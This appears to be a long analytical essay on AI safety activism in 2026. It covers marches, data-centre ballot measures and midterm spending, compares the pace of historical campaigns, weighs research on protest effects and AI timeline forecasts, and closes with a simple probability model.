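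Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026, and in August Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as its director. The group has chosen the slower work of organising rather than mobilising, in Hahrie Han's terms. Its paid staff train volunteers, who then recruit and lead teams of their own. Humans in Control (2026) wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 presidential election, so that the winner acts on them early in 2029.

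Humans in Control planned public talks across the country for 14 November 2026, called "AI Reality Check". One was at a library in Issaquah, Washington (KNKX, *AI Reality Check*). Another, supported by PauseAI's local group, was at a Catholic church in Boise, Idaho (Boise State Public Radio, *AI Reality Check*, 2026). Humans in Control does not seem to have published attendance figures. It cares more about whether volunteers stay and build teams with little help from staff, and thinks it is too early to tell whether they will.

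### Many supporters and few marchers

Opinion polls suggest that these groups have many potential recruits. In September 2025 Gallup found that 80 per cent of American adults, or more than 200 million people, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). On the highest count, 400 people marched in San Francisco in July, or about one in every 500,000 supporters. The nuclear freeze campaign, with 72 per cent support, brought roughly one in every 120 supporters to New York.

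The comparison is a little unfair to the AI campaigners because Gallup asked about rules, and someone who wants better data protection could agree without wanting a pause. Support for a pause is therefore lower than 80 per cent, but it would have to be thousands of times lower to explain the difference in turnout.

Existential risk, the campaigners' main concern, came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by Seismic, according to Transformer. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, expects protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres to attract people who would not come to one about extinction. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, written by one of the speakers, argues that the existing message could already bring in many more people. It describes the passers-by who honked and cheered in March as sympathetic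 people who had not yet joined in.

Passers-by can cheer without committing to anything, so their cheering is weak evidence for the author's view. Few AI campaigners have offered their supporters anything like the local votes that the freeze campaign could win, although opponents of data centres have.

### Local votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts for that day go up to 47 measures, depending on what they include, with similar results. Ballotpedia found that 46 of the 47 measures decided in 2026 up to 4 November went in favour of limits (Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a plan to require public hearings before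 the city could approve large industrial projects.

Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* that 77 per cent of 265,967 votes favoured restrictions. That is about 205,000 people, some five hundred times as many as joined the largest march against advanced AI. Voting is easier than marching, especially for people already at the polls, but these votes made binding rules, which none of the marches has done. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

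The campaign in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, shows that a small number of people can successfully oppose a data centre. In 2025 Smartland Energy proposed a $900 million data centre there. Residents filled public meetings and challenged the approval process until the company withdrew its zoning request. They then worked with lawyers on a measure to ban data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts.

On 3 August 2026, campaigners for a data centre ban in a small Ohio city submitted 301 signatures. Officials accepted 192, but the city's charter required 212. Two days later, hours before the deadline, the campaigners handed in another 50 and finished with 229 valid signatures. In November more than 76 per cent of voters approved the ban, as Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping From Angry and Organized* recounts. Less than two years passed between the company's proposal and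 the binding rule, and the last stage took three months. In Sunbury, another small Ohio city, more than 78 per cent voted for a similar ban, which blocked a $2 billion data centre Amazon had planned.

These campaigners had no more public support than those seeking AI safety rules. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) cites an August 2026 Heatmap poll in which 75 per cent of Americans opposed data-centre development in their communities, slightly less than the share who told Gallup they wanted AI safety rules. The difference is that a data centre has a specific location, and its neighbours expect higher electricity bills, noise and demand on their water. The campaigners were also trying to block something, and they needed very few votes, since fewer than 7,000 people voted on the average measure.

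Something similar is happening in Britain. Developers have planned at least 21 data centres in Scotland, and the supporter list of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity about a century old, has grown from 400 to 4,000.

### Whether this slows frontier AI

Many of the measures against data centres apply only above a threshold such as 25 megawatts, or only for a limited period such as 180 days, according to National Law Review. Capital B therefore overstates the results when it claims that voters everywhere but Harwood banned data centres or halted all planned ones. Some measures are much tougher. One in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it.

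A 25-megawatt limit covers the very large sites that AI companies want, but only in the town that adopts it. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and a developer that loses in one place can apply in another. Demand for data centres remains strong. The new limits may make existing data centres more valuable, since fewer competitors will open. That would help companies that already have the computers to train their next models.

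Many of the blocked projects would also have come too late to matter on short timelines. Amazon did not plan to start building its Sunbury data centre until 2028, so losing it does not reduce the company's computing power in 2027 and probably does not reduce it much in 2029.

Statewide action could do more. Texas has more than 400 data centres. Governor Greg Abbott had encouraged companies to build them but paused new connections to the power grid while the state audited its energy supply. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him in November, promised an immediate statewide moratorium on approvals and construction. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, also supported a moratorium during her campaign, though an attempt to put a statewide limit on Ohio's 2026 ballot failed to qualify. If several large states carried out such promises, companies would have to pay more or look abroad, and some training runs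 might be delayed by months. Nobody has yet shown that such effects have occurred.

Most of the local campaigners are not trying to slow the development of advanced AI. Residents who win a local vote have what they wanted, and have no particular reason to then campaign for an international treaty. Fournes still sees an opportunity for his own cause, because data centres give people a "very physical, concrete object of protest".

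### AI in the November elections

AI also influenced the contests for Congress, though it is hard to say how much. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The second figure probably overstates the issue's weight, because the question combined AI with data centres and people asked directly about one issue tend to say it matters. Shortly before the election, HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cited polls in which voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that would decide their vote.

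Public First, which supports stricter AI rules and whose funders include Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million, over a hundred times what PauseAI had spent in three years. Ten of its 17 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its rival, Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and has the backing of the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. Forty-one of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled, but many of its candidates had safe seats.

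These figures are a poor measure of public campaigning, because both groups get most of their money from people in the technology industry. Both also largely stopped backing candidates directly once the primaries were over (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, the author of the state's AI law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many of the company's employees objected.

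Candidates who opposed data centres did well. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winners of congressional races who had supported a national moratorium on building them, 17 of whom took their seats from the other party. Six new or returning governors also supported moratoria. These wins don't show that the position helped the candidates, since Democrats were winning almost everywhere that day for many reasons. But dozens of members of the new Congress have publicly promised to restrict the industry, and they will have to answer to voters who remember the promise.

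Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI law, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's, will enter the House. Other winners have begun to speak more boldly about AI's larger dangers. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat supported by Public First, promised to regulate chatbots and demand federal standards for generative AI. None of the winners quoted by NDTV Profit called for a pause.

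## What separates fast campaigns from slow ones

Three years of public campaigning on AI have produced small marches and a wave of local votes, but no national law. Comparing this with how far other campaigns had got at the same age helps show whether it is slow. Most counts in the table start when campaigners first organised around a demand, but the Florida count starts with the Parkland shooting and the count for AI experts starts with ChatGPT's release.

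| Campaign and start of the count | Mass action | Official commitment | Binding rule or decision | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US women's suffrage (1848) | 18 years | 70 years | 72 years | Yes, with poor enforcement until 1965 |
| British slave trade (May 1787) | Under 1 year | 4 years 10 months | 19 years 10 months | Yes |
| Atomic bomb programme (August 1939) | None | 10 weeks | 2 years 5 months | Yes |
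| No surprise attack on Japan (June 1945) | None | Never | Never | No rule |
| Civilian control of atomic energy (October 1945) | None | Under 8 weeks | 10 months | Partly |
| Nuclear freeze (April 1980) | 2 years 2 months | 3 years 1 month, House only | Never | No rule |
| Against the piracy bills (November 2011) | 63 days | 65 days | None needed | Yes |
| Florida gun law (February 2018) | Days | Under 23 days | 23 days | Age limit survived an appeal in 2025 |
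| British net-zero law (October 2018) | 5½ months | About 7 months | Just under 8 months | So far |
| AI experts and Biden's order (November 2022) | None | Under 8 months | 11 months | No, revoked after 15 months |
| PauseAI (2023) | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | No rule |
| ControlAI in Britain (September 2024) | None | Not yet | Not yet | No rule |
| Against the AI moratorium (June 2025) | 27 days | 28 days | None needed | So far |
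| Upper Sandusky data-centre ban (2025) | Unclear | None needed | Under 2 years | Too early to tell |

Seven of these campaigns have a date for mass action, and the median time to reach it was five and a half months. The median is about seven months without the campaign against the AI moratorium, whose few thousand callers barely count as a mass. Only the suffragists needed more than three years.

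The time from mass action to a binding rule varied far more. Florida's campaigners won one in about three weeks, the abolitionists took nineteen years, and the freeze campaign never won one. When people say that movements take decades, they are mostly describing this later stage, when campaigners already have supporters and are waiting for someone in power to act.

### Five explanations for speed

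Existing organisation is a good explanation for how fast people turned out. It fits the slave-trade petitions best, because Quakers had spent four years building the network that campaigners then used within months. Suffrage is the worst fit, since suffragists had a national association from 1869 and still waited 51 years for ratification. Even when the goal is only to draw a crowd, relying on other groups' organisation can bring out fewer people than hoped, as it did in the October 2026 walkout for a freeze on AI.

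The best evidence that campaigns win faster when they try to block something comes from the atomic scientists, since the same people lobbied the same Congress on the same subject within a year. Truman dropped the Army's bill in under eight weeks, and passing its replacement took another eight months. The strongest counterexample also comes from atomic scientists, because those who tried to block a surprise atomic attack on Japan lost within ten days. The Army's bill still had to get through Congress, while the decision to use the bomb needed only a few men who already agreed.

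A narrow demand helped in California, where Governor Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later. The governor and the subject were the same, so the bill's content is a likely reason for the different result, though he had also received his expert group's advice in between. The British ban on supplying slaves to foreign colonies fits this explanation worst. Wilberforce first proposed it in 1793, and it was about as narrow then as when it passed in 1806. Narrowing a demand wins over undecided people, but it can't move an opponent like the House of Lords, whose members didn't face election.

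Florida's gun law is the clearest example of a trigger event speeding up a campaign. Legislators who had not acted before the Parkland shooting passed the law within 23 days of it, though the same shooting produced no federal law for four years. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is the weakest example, since it brought PauseAI new volunteers but no large crowds. The campaigns against the piracy bills and the AI moratorium had no disaster to respond to, but an approaching vote gave their supporters a reason to call that week rather than the next.

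Allies in office explain Britain's net-zero law better than any other factor in the table. A minister had asked for advice on the target before Extinction Rebellion launched, and a prime minister who wanted a legacy pushed the law through. The campaign against the slave trade is harder to explain this way. William Pitt supported it from the start and was prime minister for most of it, but he never persuaded his cabinet to back it.

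Researchers also tend to rate allies highly. After six months of research, summarised in the online campaigning collection Commons Library, Social Change Lab placed a favourable political context among the three most important conditions for success, alongside nonviolence and large numbers. One expert the group interviewed guessed, without calculating the figure, that the reception protesters get from elites "may account for 80% of the variance in outcomes". A reader commenting on *Protest movements* objected that the group's literature review had graded the strength of evidence by how many studies supported a conclusion, ignoring how good the studies were.

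The fast campaigns had several of these advantages at once, so fourteen cases can't separate their effects. The piracy campaign had ready-made audiences, friendly senators and the aim of blocking legislation. Florida's had a trigger, a modest bill and a governor willing to sign it. Most clearly, the quick wins all had only one or two decisions left to secure. Florida's campaign needed the approval of a legislature and a governor from the same party, Britain's needed an order under an existing Act, and the opponents of the moratorium needed the support of four Republican senators. The abolitionists had to get through the Commons, the Lords and the cabinet, and the freeze campaign needed the Kremlin's agreement as well. The number of people who can still say no seems to predict speed better than any of the five explanations alone, although this pattern was found after the fact in a small and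 unrepresentative set of cases.

### The campaigns that nobody remembers

The campaigns in the table are unrepresentative because people mostly remember campaigns that won. The table includes some failures but leaves out the thousands of groups that printed leaflets for a year or two and then dissolved. If those groups had the same features as the winners, the features explain much less than they seem to.

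Looking only at successful campaigns can make trigger events seem more important than they are. Suppose that 100 campaigns start and ten succeed, and that nine of the ten successes and 72 of the 90 failures followed a trigger event. Campaigns with a trigger would have succeeded 9 times in 81, or 11 per cent of the time, and campaigns without one 1 time in 19, or 5 per cent. A trigger would roughly double the chance of success, but almost nine in ten campaigns that had one would still fail. The real numbers are unknown because nobody keeps a list of all the failures.

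The best-known sample of protest movements comes from the sociologist William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). It covers 53 "challenging groups" active in the United States between 1800 and 1945, each of which tried to mobilise people who were not yet organised against an opponent outside the group. Gamson counted 26 that won new advantages for the people they spoke for, and 22 that won neither advantages nor recognition from their opponents. A success rate of about half is probably too high for campaigns in general, because Gamson found his groups in historical writing and so missed any that left no trace. His results also concern how often challengers won, not how fast.

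Since Gamson's study, sociologists have widened what counts as success to include changes in public discourse, culture and everyday practices as well as policy, according to the American Sociological Association (2024). The wider definition is reasonable, but it makes success easier to find. It also makes campaigns harder to time, because a shift in everyday practices has no clear completion date.

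Ozden and Glover give a more pessimistic picture than Gamson's figures do. They write that most protest movements have little success, but that a small percentage achieve enough to justify funding a whole portfolio of groups. On that view, the average speed of famous movements like abolitionism is a poor guide for someone about to found one, because the typical new movement fails rather than winning slowly.

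### Revolutions and the 3.5 per cent rule

The largest collection of dated campaigns comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to test whether violence works. *Why Civil Resistance Works* notes that when they began, most political scientists assumed that opposition movements chose violence because it was more effective. According to Wikipedia's article on Chenoweth, 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth has put the average length of a nonviolent campaign at about three years, roughly a third as long as a violent one.

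The three-year figure would be good news for AI campaigners, but every campaign in the data set had what the researchers call a maximalist aim, such as overthrowing a government or winning territorial independence, rather than passing a law. According to Commons Library's guide to Chenoweth's work, the researchers counted a campaign as a success only if it fully achieved its goal within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome.

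Few of the policy campaigns in the table would pass that test. The abolitionists would count as a failure because petitioning against the slave trade peaked in 1792, fifteen years before the ban. The freeze campaign, which peaked in June 1982, would also fail. Extinction Rebellion would meet the deadline but might fail the requirement to have had an effect, and it had demanded net zero by 2025, not 2050. The definition suits revolutions, in which the ruler either falls or stays, but it misses most of what reformers win, since their gains are partial and come late.

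The "3.5% rule" comes from the same data. Chenoweth noticed that no government in the sample had withstood a campaign that brought 3.5 per cent of the population into a single peak event. The figure counts only the people at that event. In the United States today, 3.5 per cent is about 12 million people. The No Kings protests of October 2025 drew roughly 2 per cent, based on the organisers' estimate of 7 million, and the 1982 freeze rally drew about 0.4 per cent.

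Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that activists treat the 3.5 per cent figure as "kind of a golden rule". In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024), Chenoweth calls it a description of past movements and warns that aiming for the threshold without a broader base of support does not guarantee success. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed even though more than 6 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 per cent. The people in the original sample also weren't trying to hit a target, and a crowd that organisers assemble to reach a number may lack the planning and training that used to come before a crowd of that size.

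The rule also depends on a mechanism that reformers in a democracy can't use in the same way. A huge crowd threatens an autocrat because soldiers, officials and businesses may stop obeying him, and some of them have relatives in the crowd. An elected government facing a crowd of the same size can point to the larger number of people who voted for it. Reagan won 49 states while polls showed a large majority in favour of a nuclear freeze. According to Wikipedia's *3.5% rule*, the researcher Kyle Matthews accuses Extinction Rebellion of misusing the figure because the data mainly concern the overthrow of autocracies, not change in liberal democracies.

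In 1792, between 350,000 and 400,000 people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade, about 3.5 to 4 per cent of a population of perhaps ten million. Parliament did not abolish the trade until 1807, fifteen years later. This is only a rough comparison with movements that faced armies, and it overstates the petitioners' commitment, since signing a petition is much easier.

The old success rates may be out of date even for revolutions. Chenoweth has found that nonviolent campaigns now succeed less often than at any time in more than a century, as governments learn to counter them.

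### How long protesters hold the public's attention

For campaigns in a democracy, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) is more useful. It uses a database of about 110,000 protests and other public actions between January 2017 and May 2022. Gethin and Pons identified 14 movements by looking for sudden jumps in the number of protests on a topic. These included the Women's Marches, the March for Our Lives against gun violence, the 2019 climate strike and the protests after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in 2020. The study tracked tweets, Google searches and several large surveys before and after each movement began.

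A change after a protest may come from whatever set off the protest, so Gethin and Pons made three comparisons. They compared the whole country before and after each movement, and repeated this for six movements that organisers had planned months ahead, with no sudden event setting them off. They also compared counties that had protests with counties that had none.

Online interest jumped on the first day and returned to normal after about ten days. The share of Americans who named the protesters' issue among the country's most important problems also rose slightly, by about 0.15 standard deviations, and fell back after three or four months. For planned movements, this rise was only a third as large and disappeared after a month. Planned movements were also smaller, averaging about 600 protests each, compared with 1,800 for unplanned ones. This is the best quantitative support for the idea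 that trigger events matter, though it covers protest size and public attention, not laws.

Gethin and Pons found that protests had almost no effect on policy views. In their comparison of counties, they could rule out changes of more than one percentage point. The exception was the movement after Floyd's death, when the share of people with liberal views on racial issues rose by about 4 points nationally. The effect was much weaker in the county comparison, and Gethin and Pons can't rule out that the killing itself and the news coverage, rather than the protests, changed people's minds. Size does not explain the exception, since the Women's March of January 2017 brought out more than 4 million people and had no consistent effect on opinion.

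The paper had not been peer reviewed, and all 14 movements were liberal and took place in a polarised period, when few Americans were open to changing sides. The county comparison also misses anyone persuaded by a distant protest on television. But the results agree with the British evidence from 2019, when the public gave the environment higher priority but few people changed their underlying views.

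These findings help explain the dates in the table. If attention lasts between ten days and four months, a campaign that needs a new law has to have the bill, the votes and the signature within reach before the protest starts. Florida's governor signed the gun law two weeks before the March for Our Lives, while people were still talking about the shooting. Congressional leaders shelved the piracy bills two days after the blackout. Neither campaign had to change public opinion much, because politicians were reacting to how many people cared that week.

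### What the Tea Party rallies changed

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) found that protesters can also have large effects that last much longer. It studied the Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed the federal government's response to the 2008 financial crisis. After a few small protests in February 2009, local groups held more than 500 rallies on 15 April, the day American tax returns are due. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part. The study used the weather to estimate the rallies' effects.

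Madestam and colleagues estimated the effect of the rallies by comparing dry counties with rainy ones, which they defined as having at least a tenth of an inch of rain. People are less likely to attend a rally in the rain, and among counties with the same usual chance of rain in April, luck determines which ones get wet on a given day. If the dry counties later differed from the wet ones, the rallies were probably the reason. Comparing places with large and small rallies would not work, because conservative places would have had bigger rallies and more Republican votes anyway.

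The dry counties voted differently. Where an extra 0.1 per cent of the population protested, the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 midterm elections was 1.9 percentage points higher, so each additional protester was associated with several additional votes. Members of Congress whose districts had large rallies voted more conservatively afterwards, and Democratic members were more likely to retire if the weather had been good. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with rainfall on other days between 1980 and 2008, and rain on those days never appeared to have as large an overall effect.

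Rain could have affected the movement through something other than the size of the crowd. For instance, a sunny rally looks better on television and leaves people in a better mood. Madestam and colleagues accept this, but argue that the results would still show that the first rallies mattered to the movement's later strength.

The Tea Party rallies may seem to have had more effect than most later protests partly because the two studies measured different things. One used real votes after nineteen months, and the other used mostly survey answers. But the difference may also come from what people did after going home. Many of the Tea Party's local organisers first met at a rally. They went on to hold regular meetings, raise money and recruit volunteers, and the effect on members of Congress did not fade with time. Gethin and Pons describe many recent movements as spontaneous and short of stable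 leadership. If organising after the rallies explains the difference, a protest that leaves a local group behind is worth far more than one that does not, and organising can follow mobilising as well as come before it.

The Tea Party went from its first protests to a changed Congress in 21 months, but it did not stop the health insurance law that Democrats passed in March 2010, which most of its supporters hated. An election gave the movement a fixed date for turning local organisation into power, and Congress passed the law before then.

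### Which studies show cause and effect

In *Do Protests Work?*, Michael Dickens (2025) examined how much of the research can support a claim that protests cause change. He excluded laboratory experiments and studies that only report correlations, which left five natural experiments, in which chance decided who got a protest. Most of these used rainfall as the source of chance variation.

Much of the literature fails this test. For example, *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026), from the Climate Emergency Fund, which gives money to climate protesters, cites a study of American states between 1990 and 2007. States with more frequent climate protests had lower carbon emissions, while the number of environmental lobbying organisations made no significant difference. But states that were already turning against fossil fuels may have had both more protests and lower emissions,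 and the study's adjustment for residents' ideology can't fully remove this problem.

Dickens trusted the Tea Party study and a study of the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970. The Earth Day study found that in places where it rained that day, people surveyed years later were less supportive of environmental spending, and babies born in the 1980s had more birth defects, presumably because of pollution. He had somewhat less confidence in a study of the 2017 Women's March, which found that the marches helped female candidates in 2018. A study of civil rights protests in the 1960s found that violent protests reduced the vote for the protesters' side.

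He rejected the fifth study, about the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. The study included a test of whether rain in other periods also seemed to affect the election, and in six of nine periods it did. Rain in the fortnight around 29 April, before Floyd was killed, appeared to matter almost as much as rain during the protests. Gethin and Pons also doubted the local effects of those protests, so two separate analyses give reason to be cautious about the most famous recent example.

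Dickens pooled the Tea Party and Women's March results and estimated that when an extra 1 per cent of a population protests, the protesters' side gains about 12 points of vote share. The Women's March drew about 1 per cent of Americans, while the Tea Party rallies drew at most about a quarter of 1 per cent. To allow for equally good studies that found no effect and were never published, he added one hypothetical null result for each real one. This cut the estimate to about 6 points, and it was no longer statistically significant. He still put the probability that protests work "in certain contexts" at 90 per cent. He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI's American branch in 2024 and would have preferred to find that protests work.

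These studies all cover large, nationwide American protests over familiar issues. None examined a march of a few hundred people about a danger most voters had barely considered. Small protests may have less effect per attendee, since a crowd of 300 rarely makes the national news. But they may have more if the people who meet there go on to found local groups, as Tea Party supporters did.

The studies also measure results over very different lengths of time. The Tea Party's effect on votes appeared within nineteen months, but Earth Day's effect on attitudes was clearest among people who had been under 20 in 1970, and researchers found it in surveys taken between 1977 and 1993. *Temporalizing contention* (2026) argues that scholars should study such long-term effects more, because movements continue to matter after the visible peak of protest and the immediate political result. That is a good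 argument for historians, but a campaigner with a deadline can count only the effects that arrive before it.

### What 120 researchers think

In 2023 Social Change Lab and Apollo Academic Surveys asked 120 academics who study movements, mainly sociologists and political scientists, what makes movements succeed. *Social Change and Protests* (Apollo Academic Surveys, 2023) reports that, of the organisational factors listed, they rated the ability to "mobilise and scale quickly in response to external events" most important and decentralised decision-making least important. Among tactics, they rated the strategic use of nonviolent disruption highest. They thought infighting and unclear political objectives were the main internal threats.

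The top answer fits the table, since the website blackout, the Florida campaign and the calls against the moratorium all depended on people who could act within days. It also agrees with the finding that public attention fades within weeks or months. But the survey asked about success rather than speed, and it collected academics' opinions, not measurements. Scholars also share the bias towards famous cases, because they mostly study movements that grew large. A group that grew quickly and then collapsed would be less likely to have a book written about it.

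The way Social Change Lab recruited experts for *An expert survey on social movements and protest* may also have skewed the results. A team member explains that they listed about 100 academics whose papers they admired or who edited leading journals. Just over half replied, and the team asked them to pass the survey to two or three colleagues. More than half of the 120 respondents must therefore have come through referrals, and people tend to refer colleagues who think as they do. Academics who are enthusiastic about protest may have been keener to answer, too.

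Many respondents distrusted the questions. Pamela Oliver of the University of Wisconsin wrote that "the problem is that context always matters". James Hamilton of the University of Georgia gave every goal on one list the same rating, to make the point that any could be decisive in the right circumstances. One anonymous respondent said public opinion hardly affects policy, while others rated it extremely important. Ivaylo Dinev, a researcher in Berlin, thought movements need more time in unfavourable conditions and can succeed much more easily with powerful allies.

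Expert opinion of this kind helps rule out simple theories. If the people who know the most cases disagree this much about the role of public opinion, no campaigner should be confident in a formula. Expert opinion can also show which ideas have held up across many cases, and the value of reacting quickly is evidently one of them, but it can't show how many months a quick reaction saves. Nobody asked the academics to compare a movement with a team of lobbyists, and Social Change Lab warned readers not to use the answers to decide whether grassroots activism is more effective than policy advocacy.

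## How expecting transformative AI before 2030 changes the choice

The deadline determines whether any of these campaigns would have been fast enough, and forecasts for advanced AI differ by more than twenty years. In November 2026 one well-known group moved its main date to 2027, while a panel of experts surveyed that spring put the middle of their range at 2050. Someone who expects advanced AI in 2027 has time for a round of lobbying and little else, but someone who expects it in 2050 could fit in a campaign as long as the one against the British slave trade and have a few years left to enforce the result.

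### What the forecasters expect, and when

The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. For the 2027 forecast, they assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

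Their main new evidence was a 5 November report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the work. They would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Lifland and his co-authors extrapolated from this estimate and other figures in several ways, and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Some of these methods use Anthropic's own ratings or people's reports of how much AI speeds up their work, so several could be wrong in the same direction.

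The group's forecasts have also moved a lot within a year. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", a system that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had barely changed and that it was somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Nobody can switch between building a movement and lobbying each time a forecast changes by three years.

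Other people who follow AI closely think the group has gone too far. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disagrees more sharply. In data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google, he found that AI completes much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. He used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has published less detail, whereas METR's report covers only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they studied.

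Larger groups of forecasters expect a longer wait. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first requires a single system to pass a Turing test, do well in a school maths exam and learn an old video game, among other things. The second requires a system to pass a harder Turing test and physically assemble a model car. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked about a more demanding standard, AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of them will agree such AI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, their median year is 2050.

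| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| thezvi, November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
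| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The Metaculus and panel forecasts predate METR's report, and their timelines may have shortened since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The underestimates by superforecasters and experts are a reason to doubt dates as late as 2050, though people can underestimate progress over 18 months and still be right that the last few occupations will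 take decades to automate.

None of these events is transformative AI itself. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher for some time before the rest of society changed much. But campaigners who want to restrict how companies develop AI may need their rules in force by the time such a researcher exists, because AI that improves itself could soon advance faster than a legislature can respond.

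### Late-starting laws and the next elections

Laws often take effect well after they pass. The governor of Illinois signed an AI safety law in July 2026, but it requires audits only from 2028. If a company builds a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, that law will not yet require it to hire an auditor. Companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors a year before the Illinois law requires it, but no law holds them to that promise. Such delays give companies time to find auditors and officials time to write standards. They can also grow after a law passes, as happened when the EU postponed parts of its AI Act.

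Elections run on a fixed schedule too. The Congress that Americans elected in November 2026 will sit until January 2029. President Trump, who would probably veto a strong AI law, will also be in office until then. Britain does not have to hold a general election until August 2029. If the AI Futures forecasters are right that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, it will come before either country has to hold its next national election. A movement could not replace the people in charge by then, but it could win local votes and state laws. It could also frighten politicians who expect to face voters later, as the campaigns of 2012 and 2018 did, and American candidates start fighting primaries in early 2028.

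On a rough schedule, the electoral route to a strong federal law would take just over four years from December 2026. Suppose a movement helps elect a sympathetic president in November 2028. She takes office in January 2029 and signs a law six months later, and its main duties begin eighteen months after that, in January 2031. Six months is optimistic for Congress, which took more than four years after the Parkland shooting to pass a modest gun law.

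### A worked example

A simple model can combine the deadline, the speed of a campaign and how long its results last. Let *m* be the median number of years until transformative AI, *d* the number of years until a campaign wins a policy, and *h* the policy's half-life, the number of years within which it has an even chance of being repealed or dropped. Assume that the chance of AI arriving in a given month, if it hasn't arrived yet, is constant, and that the same is true of repeal.

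The policy has to pass two tests. First, AI must not arrive before the campaign wins. The chance of that halves every *m* years, so after *d* years it is 2^(−d/m). Then the policy must still be in force when AI does arrive. From the day of the win, arrival and repeal are in a race, with rates proportional to 1/m and 1/h, and arrival comes first with probability h/(h+m). Multiplying the two gives the chance that the policy is in force on arrival:

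2^(−d/m) × h/(h+m)

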